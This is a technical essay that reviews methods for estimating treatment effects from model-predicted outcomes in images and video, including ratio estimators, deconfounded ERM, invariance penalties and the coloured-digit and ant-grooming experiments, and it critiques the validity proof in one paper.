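This is the same division as in the earlier example with touching heads, except that any score can replace the signal. The numerator comes from the target experiment and the denominator from the labelled sample.

A researcher can put an ordinary ERM model into this formula. In the example with touching heads, the model's average prediction differs by 0.144 between the arms. In the training data, its predictions average 0.68 for grooming frames and 0.32 for the others, a difference of 0.36. Dividing 0.144 by 0.36 gives 0.40, which is the true effect.

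The score must be related to the outcome; otherwise, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is unreliable, much like an instrumental-variable estimate with a weak instrument. The usual two-step procedure hides this problem because, when the image contains no information about the outcome, every prediction is the same and the result is a precise estimate of zero effect.

Although any informative score is valid, some give more precise estimates than others. To find the best one, Rambachan and colleagues define two variables. Δᵉ is 1/P(treated and in the experiment) for treated experimental units, −1/P(untreated and in the experiment) for untreated ones, and 0 for the labelled sample. Δᵒ does the same for units with Y = 1 and Y = 0 in the labelled sample, and is 0 for the experiment. The most efficient score is

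H*(x) = E[Δᵒ | X = x] / E[(Δᵉ − τΔᵒ)² | X = x]

Computing it requires predicting the outcome, the treatment, and which of the two samples the image came from, whereas the usual procedure predicts only the outcome. Predicting the treatment is what makes a shortcut possible, but here the prediction only determines how much weight each image receives, and the same score appears in the numerator and the denominator.

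The researcher learns the score on one half of the data, computes the ratio on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The confidence interval remains valid even if all three predictive models are inaccurate, provided that the score converges as the sample grows and remains related to the outcome. If the assumptions hold, different scores should give similar estimated effects, so comparing them partly checks those assumptions.

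### Two assumptions about what stays the same

The example with the invisible treatment satisfies both Cadei and colleagues' similarity condition, a fixed P(Y|X), and Rambachan and colleagues' stability assumption, a fixed P(X|Y,Z). ERM estimates the effect as 0.144, and the ratio estimates it as 0.40. So when frames are ambiguous, ERM can misestimate the effect even if the similarity condition holds, while the ratio estimates it correctly under the stability assumption.

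The stable sensor can also correct the shortcut in the example with the drop. Because the drop affects the picture directly, the researcher has to work within each arm and needs labelled frames of both treated and control ants. The share of grooming in arm t is

(E′[H(X) | T = t] − E[H(X) | Y = 0, T = t]) / (E[H(X) | Y = 1, T = t] − E[H(X) | Y = 0, T = t])

For the treated ants, the model's average prediction was 0.167 in the target experiment, and in training it was 0.252 with grooming and 0.083 without. The formula gives (0.167 − 0.083)/(0.252 − 0.083), or 50%, which is correct. The false effect disappears even though the model still uses the drop.

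This does not work if treated ants never groom in training, because there are no frames from which to compute the 0.252. Rambachan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every outcome to occur under both treatments in the labelled sample. They also assume that every image has some chance of occurring under each outcome, which they call a mild condition. Taken literally, this assumption excludes recoverable outcomes, the case in which similarity is most plausible.

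The choice between the two assumptions depends on the recording. Similarity is easier to defend when a video clearly shows what the ants are doing. The assumption that ash affects the sensor in the same way everywhere is more plausible when a satellite image only hints at whether a field has burned. The different lamps and rims in the two ant experiments could make the ratio inaccurate.

### Forests, Smartcards and burned fields

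Rambachan and colleagues first tested the method in simulations that combined real satellite data with artificial treatment effects of 0 to 20 percentage points. In one set, on forest cover in Uganda, the model distinguished forested from unforested land very well. It scored a random forested grid cell above a random unforested one about 97% of the time. Even so, the usual procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in as few as 25% of simulations when that effect was not zero. In a second set, based on villages in India, the figure fell to 0%. The intervals from the ratio contained the true effect close to 95% of the time in both sets. These simulations satisfied the stability assumption by design, so they support the mathematics but don't test whether the assumption holds in practice.

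The test on real effects used an experiment in Andhra Pradesh, India, where the government introduced Smartcards, a biometric system for paying benefits. It randomly chose which subdistricts received them early, in 2010. The outcomes were three measures of village poverty from 2012–2013. For each village, the researchers had 50 measures of night-time light and 4,000 numbers summarising satellite images.

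Because the original study had measured the outcomes, they could compute the effect directly from all 291 subdistricts. They then hid the outcomes in 155 of these, including every treated one. The other 136 were untreated buffer areas, and villages outside the study provided further labels. The ratio gave these estimates:

| Measure of poverty | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Standard error |
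|---|---|---|
| Village in the bottom quarter for consumption | −5.3 | 4.4 |
| Village with only low-income households | −2.6 | 2.2 |
| Village with only low- and middle-income households | −4.5 | 3.6 |

All three estimates had the same sign as the direct estimates and were similar in size. The confidence interval for consumption was about as wide as the direct one, and the interval for low- and middle-income households was 31% wider. For consumption, predicting the treatment and the sample as well as the outcome reduced the standard error by 40%, from 7.3 to 4.4 points. At a cost of $0.50 per person surveyed, leaving out the hidden outcomes would have saved about $3 million.

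In an earlier version of the exercise, reported in the October 2025 draft, Rambachan and colleagues first hid a random half of the outcomes in the experimental villages, and then instead hid the outcomes of all the treated villages. Both times, their estimates were again close to the direct ones. They put the savings at $3.6 million for the random half.

The agreement is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding. None of the three effects in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the standard errors are so large that the method could miss by several points and still appear to agree. The satellite images also date from 2019, several years after the outcomes. The labelled sample has the same lag, so the lag alone does not invalidate the method, but it does give the Smartcards more time to change how villages look in ways unrelated to their poverty in 2013. The researchers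 tested for such direct effects and found none that were significant for the two income measures, but a marginally significant one for consumption.

No direct estimate exists for crop burning in Punjab. The usual procedure estimates that offering farmers a payment contract reduced burning by 7.5 percentage points, while the ratio gives about 14. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure may understate the effect by 47%. The ratio also roughly doubles the standard error, from 3.8 to 7.8 points, so the larger estimate is no more clearly different from zero than the smaller one.

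The labels may also bias the estimate, because they come from random spot checks in which surveyors could only tell whether a field had burned in the days before their visit. If some of the fields they recorded as unburned had burned earlier and still looked burned from above, the difference in satellite scores between fields labelled burned and unburned would be too small. Dividing by this difference would then make the estimated effect too large.

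## What happened when the true effect was known?

Cadei and colleagues (2025) tested ERM twice against a known effect. The first test used synthetic images of handwritten digits, where the true effect follows from the equations that generate the data. The second used the two ant experiments, where the known effect came from human labels.

They compared plain ERM with two invariance methods and their own method, *deconfounded empirical risk minimisation* (DERM). Of the invariance methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation with the same best predictor in every part of the training data, and variance risk extrapolation (vREx) penalises differences in loss between those parts. DERM reweights the training examples so that the experimental settings carry less information about the outcome.

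### The coloured digits

CausalMNIST imitates a study of whether the colour of a pen affects which number people choose to write. The pen colour T (black or white) is the treatment, the background colour W (red or green) is a covariate, U is the padding, and the digit Y is the outcome. The training experiment is randomised:

P(T = 1) = 0.5, P(W = 1) = 0.5, P(U = 1) = 0.02

Y = T·R₁ + W·R₂ + U·R₃

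Each R is a random whole number from 0 to 3. A program then picks a real handwritten image of the digit Y and adds the colours and padding. Since R₁ averages 1.5, changing the pen from T = 0 to T = 1 raises the digit by 1.5 on average.

The four target experiments are not randomised. In all of them, T = 1 in 90% of images with W = 1 and in 10% of images with W = 0. Two of them generate the digit as

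Y = R₁ + W·R₂ + U·R₃

The first term is now present whichever pen the writer uses, so the pen has no effect. The other two use

Y = (T or U)·R₁ + R₄

where R₄ is a random whole number from 0 to 6, and "T or U" equals 1 if either setting is on. Here the pen matters only when there is no padding, so the effect is 1.5 × (1 − P(U = 1)).

| Target experiment | P(W = 1) | P(U = 1) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
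| No effect, 5% padded | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| No effect, 50% padded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Varying effect, 20% padded | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Varying effect, 50% padded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the two targets with no effect, the background is a confounder because it influences both the pen and the digit. With 50% padding, for example, W = 1 in 90% of the images with one pen and in 10% of those with the other. The average digits for the two pens would therefore differ by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 even if every label were correct.

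To remove this confounding, the team used *augmented inverse probability weighting* (AIPW):

τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂(Wᵢ,1) − μ̂(Wᵢ,0) + Tᵢ(g(Xᵢ) − μ̂(Wᵢ,1))/ê(Wᵢ) − (1 − Tᵢ)(g(Xᵢ) − μ̂(Wᵢ,0))/(1 − ê(Wᵢ)) ]

Here g(Xᵢ) is the digit the model predicts for image i, μ̂(w,t) is an estimate of the average prediction for background w and pen t, and ê(w) is the estimated probability that T = 1 given the background. The first two terms compare the pens on the same background. The other two correct errors in μ̂, so the method works if either μ̂ or ê is right.

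Cadei and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples if g is conditionally calibrated and the product of the errors in μ̂ and ê shrinks fast enough. When they used the true digits in the formula instead of predictions, the average bias was at most 0.04 in every experiment, so any much larger bias must come from the predictions.

### Bias over 50 repetitions

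In each repetition, the team generated 10,000 training images and trained a small image network on them from scratch. They then applied it to 10,000 new images from the training distribution and 10,000 from each target. The table shows the average bias in the estimated effect, with the standard deviation across repetitions:

| Method | Same distribution as training | No effect, 5% padded | No effect, 50% padded | Varying effect, 20% padded | Varying effect, 50% padded |
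|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True digits | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| ERM | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 1.05 ± 0.15 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 0.85 ± 0.17 |
| vREx | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.15 | 1.05 ± 0.14 | 0.55 ± 0.17 | 0.82 ± 0.14 |
| IRM | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.18 | 1.02 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.18 | 0.77 ± 0.17 |
| DERM | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.14 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.27 | 0.45 ± 0.12 |

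ERM had no bias on new images from the training distribution, but its bias was large in all four targets. In the target with 5% padding, its predictions would have led someone to conclude that the pen changes the digit by 0.86 on average, when it makes no difference. The invariance methods did only slightly better. Their largest improvement was in the target with 20% padding, where IRM reduced the bias from 0.64 to 0.45.

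DERM removed more than 80% of ERM's bias in the two targets with less padding, but less than half in the two with 50% padding. It also introduced a bias of 0.10 on the training distribution, where ERM had none.

DERM's average bias of 0.08 in the target with 20% padding also understates its typical error. Its estimates varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.27, so its root-mean-square error was √(0.08² + 0.27²) = 0.28, compared with 0.66 for ERM. This variation matters because a team with only one training experiment would get just one of those estimates.

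### Why ERM found an effect that did not exist

The bias in the first target comes mainly from images with T = 0 and W = 0. In training, the digit in such an image can differ from 0 only if there is padding, so it is 0 in

0.98 + 0.02 × 1/4 = 98.5%

of them. About 2,500 of the 10,000 training images have these colours, and only about 38 of those show another digit. All 38 have padding, which the network can see. Without padding, the digit is always 0, so this is a case of missing support.

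These colours appear in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the images in the target with 5% padding. Most of those images have no padding and show 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. A network that always predicted 0 for them would be 1.5 too low on average. Training included all the digits from 0 to 3 with the other pen and the same background, so the network can predict those correctly. The difference between the two pens would then look like an effect of 1.5.

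The equations also give the bias of two idealised models. One ignores the digit and predicts the average training digit for the settings it sees. It would estimate the effect as 1.5 in every target. The other reads a digit correctly if that digit occurred with the same three settings in training, and otherwise predicts the average for those settings.

| Target experiment | Images with a combination of digit and settings absent from training | Bias if the model ignores the digit | Bias if it reads only familiar combinations | ERM's actual bias |
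|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, 5% padded | 63% | 1.50 | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| No effect, 50% padded | 27% | 1.50 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Varying effect, 20% padded | 67% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Varying effect, 50% padded | 42% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The model that reads only familiar combinations comes within about 0.1 of ERM's bias in three of the four targets. It overestimates the bias in the target with 5% padding, so the real networks probably read some digits correctly in colours that had appeared only with zeros in training. The results show that missing combinations could produce errors of roughly the observed size, though they don't prove that the networks worked this way.

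The bias does not consistently grow with the share of unfamiliar images. With no true effect, the target with 5% padding has more than twice as many unfamiliar images as the target with 50% padding, but ERM's bias is smaller on it. One reason may be that only about 200 training images have padding, so an ordinary shortage of examples may have added to the bias on the 50% target. This shortage could also partly explain why DERM did badly on that target.

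### Changing the causal estimator

A different estimator did not rescue ERM. The team repeated the analysis with three alternatives to AIPW, all of which use flexible models to estimate treatment effects: X-learner, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) and causal forests. ERM's average bias with each was:

| Estimator | No effect, 5% padded | No effect, 50% padded | Varying effect, 20% padded | Varying effect, 50% padded |
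|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| X-learner | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| BART | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Causal forest | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

All four estimators receive the same predicted digits. They can adjust for the background's influence on the choice of pen, but they cannot detect that many of the predicted zeros were really ones, twos and threes.

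The choice of estimator affected DERM's bias more on the training distribution than in the targets with 50% padding. On the training distribution, the bias ranged from 0.10 with AIPW to 0.32 with X-learner. In the targets, it stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 when there was no effect and between 0.45 and 0.53 when the effect varied.

### From one ant experiment to another

The digit networks learned from scratch on artificial data. The ant test is closer to how scientists would use such a model, because it applies pretrained encoders to footage from two real experiments.

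The newer experiment supplied the training data, 158,400 labelled frames, and ISTAnt was the target. The newer experiment had 15 groups of ants in each of two particle treatments and 14 in the control. Besides the poorer lighting and higher rim, its footage had a slightly lower resolution (700 by 700 pixels), and the nestmates wore yellow and blue dots instead of orange and blue. A different person also labelled the frames.

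Cadei and colleagues trained prediction heads on five encoders: two sizes of a standard vision transformer (ViT), two sizes of CLIP, and DINOv2. They added up the predictions for each ISTAnt video and estimated the effect with AIPW, adjusting for the day, time of day, batch, position and annotator.

The same procedure, applied to the human labels, gave a difference of about 40 half-second clips per video between the two particle types. This is 20 seconds of grooming, or 3.3% of a ten-minute video. Errors in 1.5% of frames could hide the whole effect if they all fell in the smaller arm and went in the same direction, according to the earlier formula for the largest possible bias.

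The methods ranked in the same order as on the digits. ERM consistently underestimated the effect or missed it. IRM and vREx did better, but some of their confidence intervals were wrong. DERM's intervals counted as correct for all five encoders, and it was the only method that never estimated the effect with the wrong sign.

The team describes this as the first valid causal inference on a scientific experiment with complex recordings and no human annotations. The result is encouraging because the models had to handle real changes in lighting, equipment and treatment. Its strength depends on what counted as a correct interval and on why ERM failed.

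### What counted as a correct interval

The team counted a model's interval as correct if it overlapped the one from the human labels by at least 33%. Suppose the human labels gave an interval from 5 to 35 seconds, centred on 20 (the width is invented for this example). A model's interval of the same width would count as correct if its centre were anywhere from 0 to 40 seconds, so an estimate of no effect or of twice the true effect could pass.

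The rule is also lenient because both intervals are computed from the same 44 videos and share much of their uncertainty, which comes from the small number of ant groups. A stricter test would compare the predicted and human-labelled grooming times video by video and put an interval around the difference between the two estimated effects.

In the digit test, the equations fix the true effect exactly, but in the ant test the 20-second reference is itself an estimate. It comes from a limited number of groups, and another set of ants given the same particles would produce a somewhat different figure. This doesn't matter for judging whether a model can replace human labels on these videos, but it limits what we can learn from them about the particles.

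### How the team chose the models

For each method and encoder, the team tried a range of learning rates and kept the model with the smallest treatment effect bias on the training experiment. The model also had to be more than 80% accurate on 1,000 random frames. If grooming occurs in fewer than 20% of frames, a model that never predicts it would pass that check.

The team applied this procedure to every method and used no labels from ISTAnt, so it gave DERM no obvious unfair advantage. But it is a poor way to screen out shortcuts. In the digit test, ERM had no bias on the training distribution but a large bias on all the others.

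The selection rule may still have affected the comparison. A team that chose its models by validation loss, as many would by default, might see a different gap between ERM and DERM.

### Why the ant test is weak evidence about shortcuts

Because the treatments look the same on video in both ant experiments, a model cannot have learned that a visible treatment means less grooming. It could have used cues to other experimental settings, such as lighting, batch or grid position. The published comparison does not show whether any of the models did this.

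Ambiguous frames and an invisible treatment could also explain ERM's underestimates, because they can shrink an estimate towards zero without any shortcut, as in the earlier examples. This shrinkage alone should not reverse the sign of the effect, but chance might, given so few videos and such a small effect.

DERM could reduce the shrinkage without removing a single shortcut, because its weights make grooming and non-grooming frames count equally. Suppose that the model can see only whether the ants' heads touch, that this signal is right 80% of the time, and that ants groom in 10% of training frames. A treatment that raises grooming by 10 percentage points then raises the share of frames with touching heads by 6 points. The two ways of training would give:

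| Training | Prediction if heads touch | Prediction if heads are apart | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.8% | 2.7% | 6 × 0.281 = 1.7 points |
| Grooming and non-grooming frames weighted equally | 80% | 20% | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points |

The reweighting doubles the estimated effect, although neither model uses the lighting or the pen lines. The team could have separated the two explanations by including a version of ERM that balanced the grooming and non-grooming frames but ignored the settings. None of the four methods they compared does this.

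Two further differences between the experiments could have changed the estimates. Grooming becomes less frequent as a recording goes on, so it was probably rarer in the half-hour training videos than it would have been in ten-minute ones. A model trained on them may predict too little grooming in ISTAnt, which would make the estimated effect smaller. The newer labels also count short pauses as grooming. If a model learned to do the same, and this lengthened grooming time by 10% in both arms, the estimated effect would be 10% larger. These errors could partly cancel out, so a model could produce an estimate near 20 seconds without labelling the behaviour correctly.

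The digit test is therefore the better evidence about shortcuts, because its settings are visible, its true effects are known exactly, and its equations determine which combinations are missing. But its designers chose those equations to make the problem severe. The test shows that ERM can fail badly in this way, but it doesn't show how often real experiments have missing combinations.

### One target experiment

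The team trained all the models on the same 44 videos and tested them on the same 44 others, so the five encoders do not amount to five replications. If something about these two experiments happened to suit DERM, it could have helped DERM with every encoder.

The ants in the target experiment also had much in common. *ISTAnt* (Cadei, Locatello and colleagues, 2024), the experiment's data record, reports that all the workers came from the laboratory's stock colony, which was collected in the botanical garden in Jena, Germany, in 2022. Testing another colony, species or behaviour would give more information than testing a sixth encoder.

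The direction of the transfer may also matter. The models learned from the poorer footage and worked on the better footage. The team notes that this is realistic because laboratories tend to improve their equipment over time. A model trained on clear video might do worse on footage where a high rim hides some of the ants.

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the ant test or published a similar one with a different pair of real experiments. Two papers from the summer of 2026 test causal methods on images or video, but they address other problems.

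In *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments*, Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,000 *Super Mario Bros.* levels played by fixed software agents. The true effects are known by construction, as in CausalMNIST. But the treatment is a feature of the video, and the outcome is how an audience responds. The video comes before the outcome, so the benchmark does not test anticausal prediction.

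*Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) comes closer, because its images record the outcome. One of its experiments uses synthetic microscope images of up to 40 cells. The treatment changes how blurred an image is, and the chance of treatment depends on whether the image has fewer than 20 cells. The aim is to separate the treatment's effect on blur from the number of cells.

The method learns a score from a description of the image's style. Test images with a score below 0.2 had an average blur of 10.0, compared with 34.6 for those above 0.8, so the score picked up the blur. The experiment addresses a related difficulty, which is that cell count influences both the treatment and the picture. However, it does not test the case where ERM failed on the digits, in which a model trained on one labelled experiment is applied to another where the treatment has a different effect.

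## Can training make a model ignore the experimental settings?

Deconfounded ERM belongs to a family of methods that use the recorded settings during training so that the model will not rely on them later. Most of these methods aim at the same condition. If φ(X) is the representation from which the model makes its prediction, the condition is

φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This means φ(X) is independent of Z given Y. The representation must have the same distribution for treated and control ants among frames that show grooming, and also among frames that don't.

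In the earlier training experiment, treated ants groom in 10% of frames and control ants in 50%, and a drop of liquid marks the treated ants. A representation that records only whether the heads touch satisfies the condition, because heads touch in 80% of grooming frames and 20% of other frames for both treated and control ants. ERM's predictions violate the condition because, for a grooming ant with touching heads, they give a 30.8% chance of grooming if there is a drop and 80% if there is none.

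### Why the condition holds the outcome fixed

Holding Y fixed allows the model's predictions to differ between arms to the extent that the ants' behaviour differs. If training instead required φ(X) ⊥ Z, so that the representation had no connection with the settings at all, the model's average prediction would have to be the same in both arms, and it would estimate every treatment effect as zero.

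Which of the two conditions is right depends on the causal direction, as Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021. They started from a requirement on single examples, *counterfactual invariance*:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Here X(z) is what the input would have been if Z had been z. Nobody observes both versions of the same input, so they worked out what the requirement implies for ordinary data:

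- In anticausal prediction, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- In causal prediction, if an unobserved common cause links Y and Z, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- In causal prediction, if Y and Z are linked only because of how someone selected the data, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This also requires that the part of X affected by Z says nothing more about Y once Z and the rest of X are given.

In the anticausal case, such as a film review, the reviewer's rating and the film's genre both shape the text, and the words that express the rating are related to the genre only through the rating. In the causal case, a model might predict how many readers will find a product review helpful. Their votes depend on the text, and perhaps also on a common cause such as the type of product. Conditioning on the votes would create a link between the text and that common cause, because both affect the votes.

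Veitch and colleagues assume that Z does not cause Y, as in the film reviews, but in the ant experiments the treatment (Z) may well affect grooming (Y). If it does, changing the treatment would change the grooming and hence the video, and a counterfactually invariant model would have to ignore that change. The condition with Y held fixed still makes sense, because it concerns only the treatment's effects on the video that don't pass through grooming.

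### Turning the condition into a penalty

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that grows as the predictions depart from the condition. They measure the departure with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Given two groups of predictions, the MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen class can find between them. If the class is rich enough, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a binary outcome and setting, the penalty is

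MMD(grooming frames, treated against control) + MMD(other frames, treated against control)

In one test, BERT predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews in which the words "the" and "a" had been altered to carry a random marker, which was then associated with the rating. Switching the marker should not affect the predicted rating. With the conditional penalty, it changed the prediction in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the unconditional penalty, for f(X) ⊥ Z, was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy. When BERT instead predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing", the unconditional penalty made it more sensitive to changes in the reviews' sentiment.

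Another test used pairs of sentences, some of which contradict each other. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not", so a model can treat negation as evidence of contradiction. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair. A constant answer satisfies the condition perfectly, so every method of this kind has to balance the penalty against the loss.

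Veitch and colleagues also prove that, in anticausal prediction, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest in the target among such models, provided that P(Y) and the causal relationships stay the same. A biologist needs more than this, because a new treatment may change P(Y), which is how often the ants groom overall, and a low loss does not ensure a correct treatment effect. The penalty also enforces only a consequence of counterfactual invariance, so a model could satisfy that condition and still respond to the setting in individual cases.

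The MMD is one way to measure dependence. An *adversarial* method instead trains a second network to predict the setting from the representation and the outcome, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail. If the second network is too weak, its failure is little evidence that the condition holds. Other methods penalise the *mutual information* I(φ(X); Z | Y), which is zero exactly when the condition holds. With high-dimensional representations, this quantity has to be estimated or bounded, and Cadei and colleagues describe direct methods of enforcing the condition as computationally demanding and hard to estimate.

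All these conditional penalties need enough frames of each kind. In the running example, a training batch of 256 frames contains about 13 that show treated ants grooming, so a penalty computed from those frames will vary considerably from batch to batch.

### Combining weights with a penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid splitting the data by outcome. They first give each training example a weight:

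u(y, v) = P(Y = y) P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

V is an auxiliary label for the suspected shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, and is needed only for the training data. Weighting makes the training data resemble a population in which Y and V are unrelated but each value of Y and of V is as common as before. For the ants, the weights would be 3 for treated grooming frames, 0.78 for other treated frames, 0.6 for control grooming frames and 1.4 for other control frames. Grooming then accounts for 30% of the total weight in each arm.

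In this imitated population, a representation can describe the outcome without revealing V. Makar and colleagues can therefore penalise any dependence between φ(X) and V without conditioning on Y:

Σᵢ uᵢ L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + α × MMD²(φ(X) for V = 0, φ(X) for V = 1)

The MMD penalty uses the same weights, and α sets its strength. With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, but in small samples they make the result depend heavily on a few examples. The penalty reduces the resulting variation. Without the weights, the penalty would push the model to ignore real differences in the outcome.

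The best predictor in the balanced population provably has the same expected loss however Y and V are related in the target. This assumes that P(Y) stays the same, that V does not cause Y, and that every combination of Y and V occurs in training. If training only brings the MMD below a small number τ, the target loss can exceed the balanced-population loss by at most 2τ, provided that the representation determines the outcome.

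For linear models, the penalty limits the weight vector's component along Δ, the difference between the average inputs at V = 0 and V = 1, to a length of at most τ/‖Δ‖. A more conspicuous cue makes ‖Δ‖ larger, so the penalty restricts its use more tightly. This restriction can improve accuracy in small samples even when the cue and the outcome are uncorrelated, as it did in a test with bird photographs.

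Their more realistic test concerned pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it:

| Training method | Same link between sex and pneumonia | No link |
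|---|---|---|
| ERM with a penalty on large weights | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same with example weights | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD penalty without example weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD penalty within each outcome, without example weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Example weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| vREx | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The combination did best when the link disappeared. The results are averages over five splits of the data. ERM's standard error was about 0.07 in both columns, so the gap between ERM and the weighted version is uncertain. The combination's advantage over weights alone is clearer (0.75 against 0.69, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.019).

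AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients correctly. A model can rank every frame perfectly and still give the wrong average for an arm, so these results do not show that the method would recover a treatment effect.

### How deconfounded ERM weights the frames

Cadei and colleagues use weights without a penalty. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each combination of recorded settings z and outcome y, compute its share of the training frames, P(y, z).
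2. For each z, compute the variance of the outcome, Var(Y | z).
3. Give each frame the weight w(y, z) below.
4. Train the model to minimise Σᵢ w(yᵢ, zᵢ) L(g(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The weight is

w(y, z) = [1 / P(y, z)] × Var(Y | z) / [k Σ_z′ Var(Y | z′)]

Here k is the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for grooming. The paper's formula leaves out k, so its weights are k times as large, but the same model has the lowest weighted loss either way.

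In the running example, each arm has half of the frames. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for treated ants and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for control ants, which add up to 0.34. The weights are:

| Frames | Share of training frames | Share after weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, grooming | 5% | 0.09/0.68 = 13.2% | 2.65 |
| Treated, not grooming | 45% | 0.09/0.68 = 13.2% | 0.29 |
| Control, grooming | 25% | 0.25/0.68 = 36.8% | 1.47 |
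| Control, not grooming | 25% | 0.25/0.68 = 36.8% | 1.47 |

Grooming now makes up half of the weight in each arm, so the drop is no longer evidence for or against grooming. The best prediction is 80% if the heads touch and 20% if they do not, with or without a drop. In the earlier target experiment, where the new treatment had no effect, the average prediction is 50% in both arms, so the false effect of −0.33 disappears.

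The same model would do worse than ERM if the treatment still worked as it had in training. Treated ants would groom in 10% of frames, but the model would predict 35.6% on average. It would estimate an effect of −0.144, while ERM would correctly estimate −0.40.

The variance in the formula also limits how much the model depends on rare events. For a binary outcome, a frame's weight is proportional to the share of frames with the *other* outcome under the same settings, divided by how common those settings are. In the earlier case, treated ants groomed in only 0.1% of their frames, perhaps in a single bout. Makar and colleagues' method would multiply the weight of each of these grooming frames by 250, so together they would account for an eighth of the total weight. Deconfounded ERM would multiply it by about 4, so they would account for 0.2%. But it would also reduce the weight of the other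 treated frames, so the model would learn very little about treated ants.

### When one arm never shows the outcome

If treated ants never groom in training, the grooming label has zero variance in the treated group, so every treated frame gets zero weight. The model then learns only from frames of control ants. Nothing in these frames links the drop to less grooming, but the model also can't learn from them how a drop changes the image.

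Cadei and colleagues acknowledge that models with spurious rules can minimise the weighted loss. They argue that nothing in training favours these models, because the task doesn't reward detecting the settings. This is plausible for a cue the model could learn to use, but the model could still mishandle an unfamiliar drop. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment, networks lost accuracy when an irrelevant line in the images was brighter than in training.

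A penalty that enforces φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y would not solve the problem either. If heads touch in all grooming frames and in no others, a model could learn the rule "grooming if the heads touch and there is no drop". In training, all grooming frames come from control ants, so this rule gives 1 for every grooming frame and 0 for every other frame, in both arms. It therefore satisfies the condition but misses all grooming by treated ants in the target.

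When there are more than two possible outcomes, an arm can include several and still lack others. In the coloured digits without padding, images with one colour setting switched on show only 0 to 3, while images with both switched on can show up to 6. Reweighting cannot add a 5 to the first group, so the colours remain informative. Cadei and colleagues keep these images, with weights that reflect their variance, because leaving them out could lose a substantial part of the data.

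### A theorem about valid transfer

The published paper has a theorem that the condition makes a model's estimated effects valid in a new experiment. As before, P describes the training experiment and P′ the target, although the paper uses the prime the other way round. The model is g(X) = h(φ(X)), where h is the prediction head. The theorem assumes that:

- the true labels would be enough to identify the ATE in each experiment
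- the two experiments are similar, so P(Y|X) is the same for every measurement that can occur in both
- h is Bayes-optimal in the training experiment, so h(φ(X)) = E[Y | φ(X)]
- the representation transfers, meaning that P(φ(X)|Y) = P′(φ(X)|Y) for every outcome that can occur in either experiment
- φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y in the target experiment

The conclusion is that g is conditionally calibrated in the target, and therefore gives the correct ATE.

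Training can enforce the last assumption only in the labelled experiment, but the theorem requires it to hold in the unlabelled one. For example, the rule that misses grooming by treated ants satisfies the assumption in the labelled experiment but violates it in the unlabelled one, where it outputs 1 for grooming control ants and 0 for grooming treated ants.

To prove the theorem, Cadei and colleagues try to show that the average prediction for frames with outcome y is y itself, whatever the settings:

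E′[h(φ(X)) | Y = y, Z = z]

= E′[h(φ(X)) | Y = y] (the condition)

= E[h(φ(X)) | Y = y] (the representation transfers)

= E[E[Y | φ(X)] | Y = y] (h is Bayes-optimal)

= E′[E[Y | φ(X)] | Y = y] (the representation transfers)

= E′[E[Y | X] | Y = y] (sufficiency)

= E′[E′[Y | X] | Y = y] (similarity)

= y (law of iterated expectations)

*Sufficiency* means that the representation keeps all the information about the outcome, so E[Y | φ(X)] = E[Y | X]. The proof uses sufficiency, although the theorem does not list it as an assumption.

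### Where the proof breaks down

The last step is wrong in general. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of E′[Y | X] over *all* frames equals the average of Y, but the law does not cover an average over only the frames where Y = y.

The earlier example with an invisible treatment is a counterexample. The model's only input was whether the ants' heads touched, and grooming made up half of the frames in both experiments. All the assumptions hold, including sufficiency, but the average prediction is 0.68 for grooming frames and 0.32 for the others, instead of 1 and 0. The estimated effect is 0.144 instead of 0.40.

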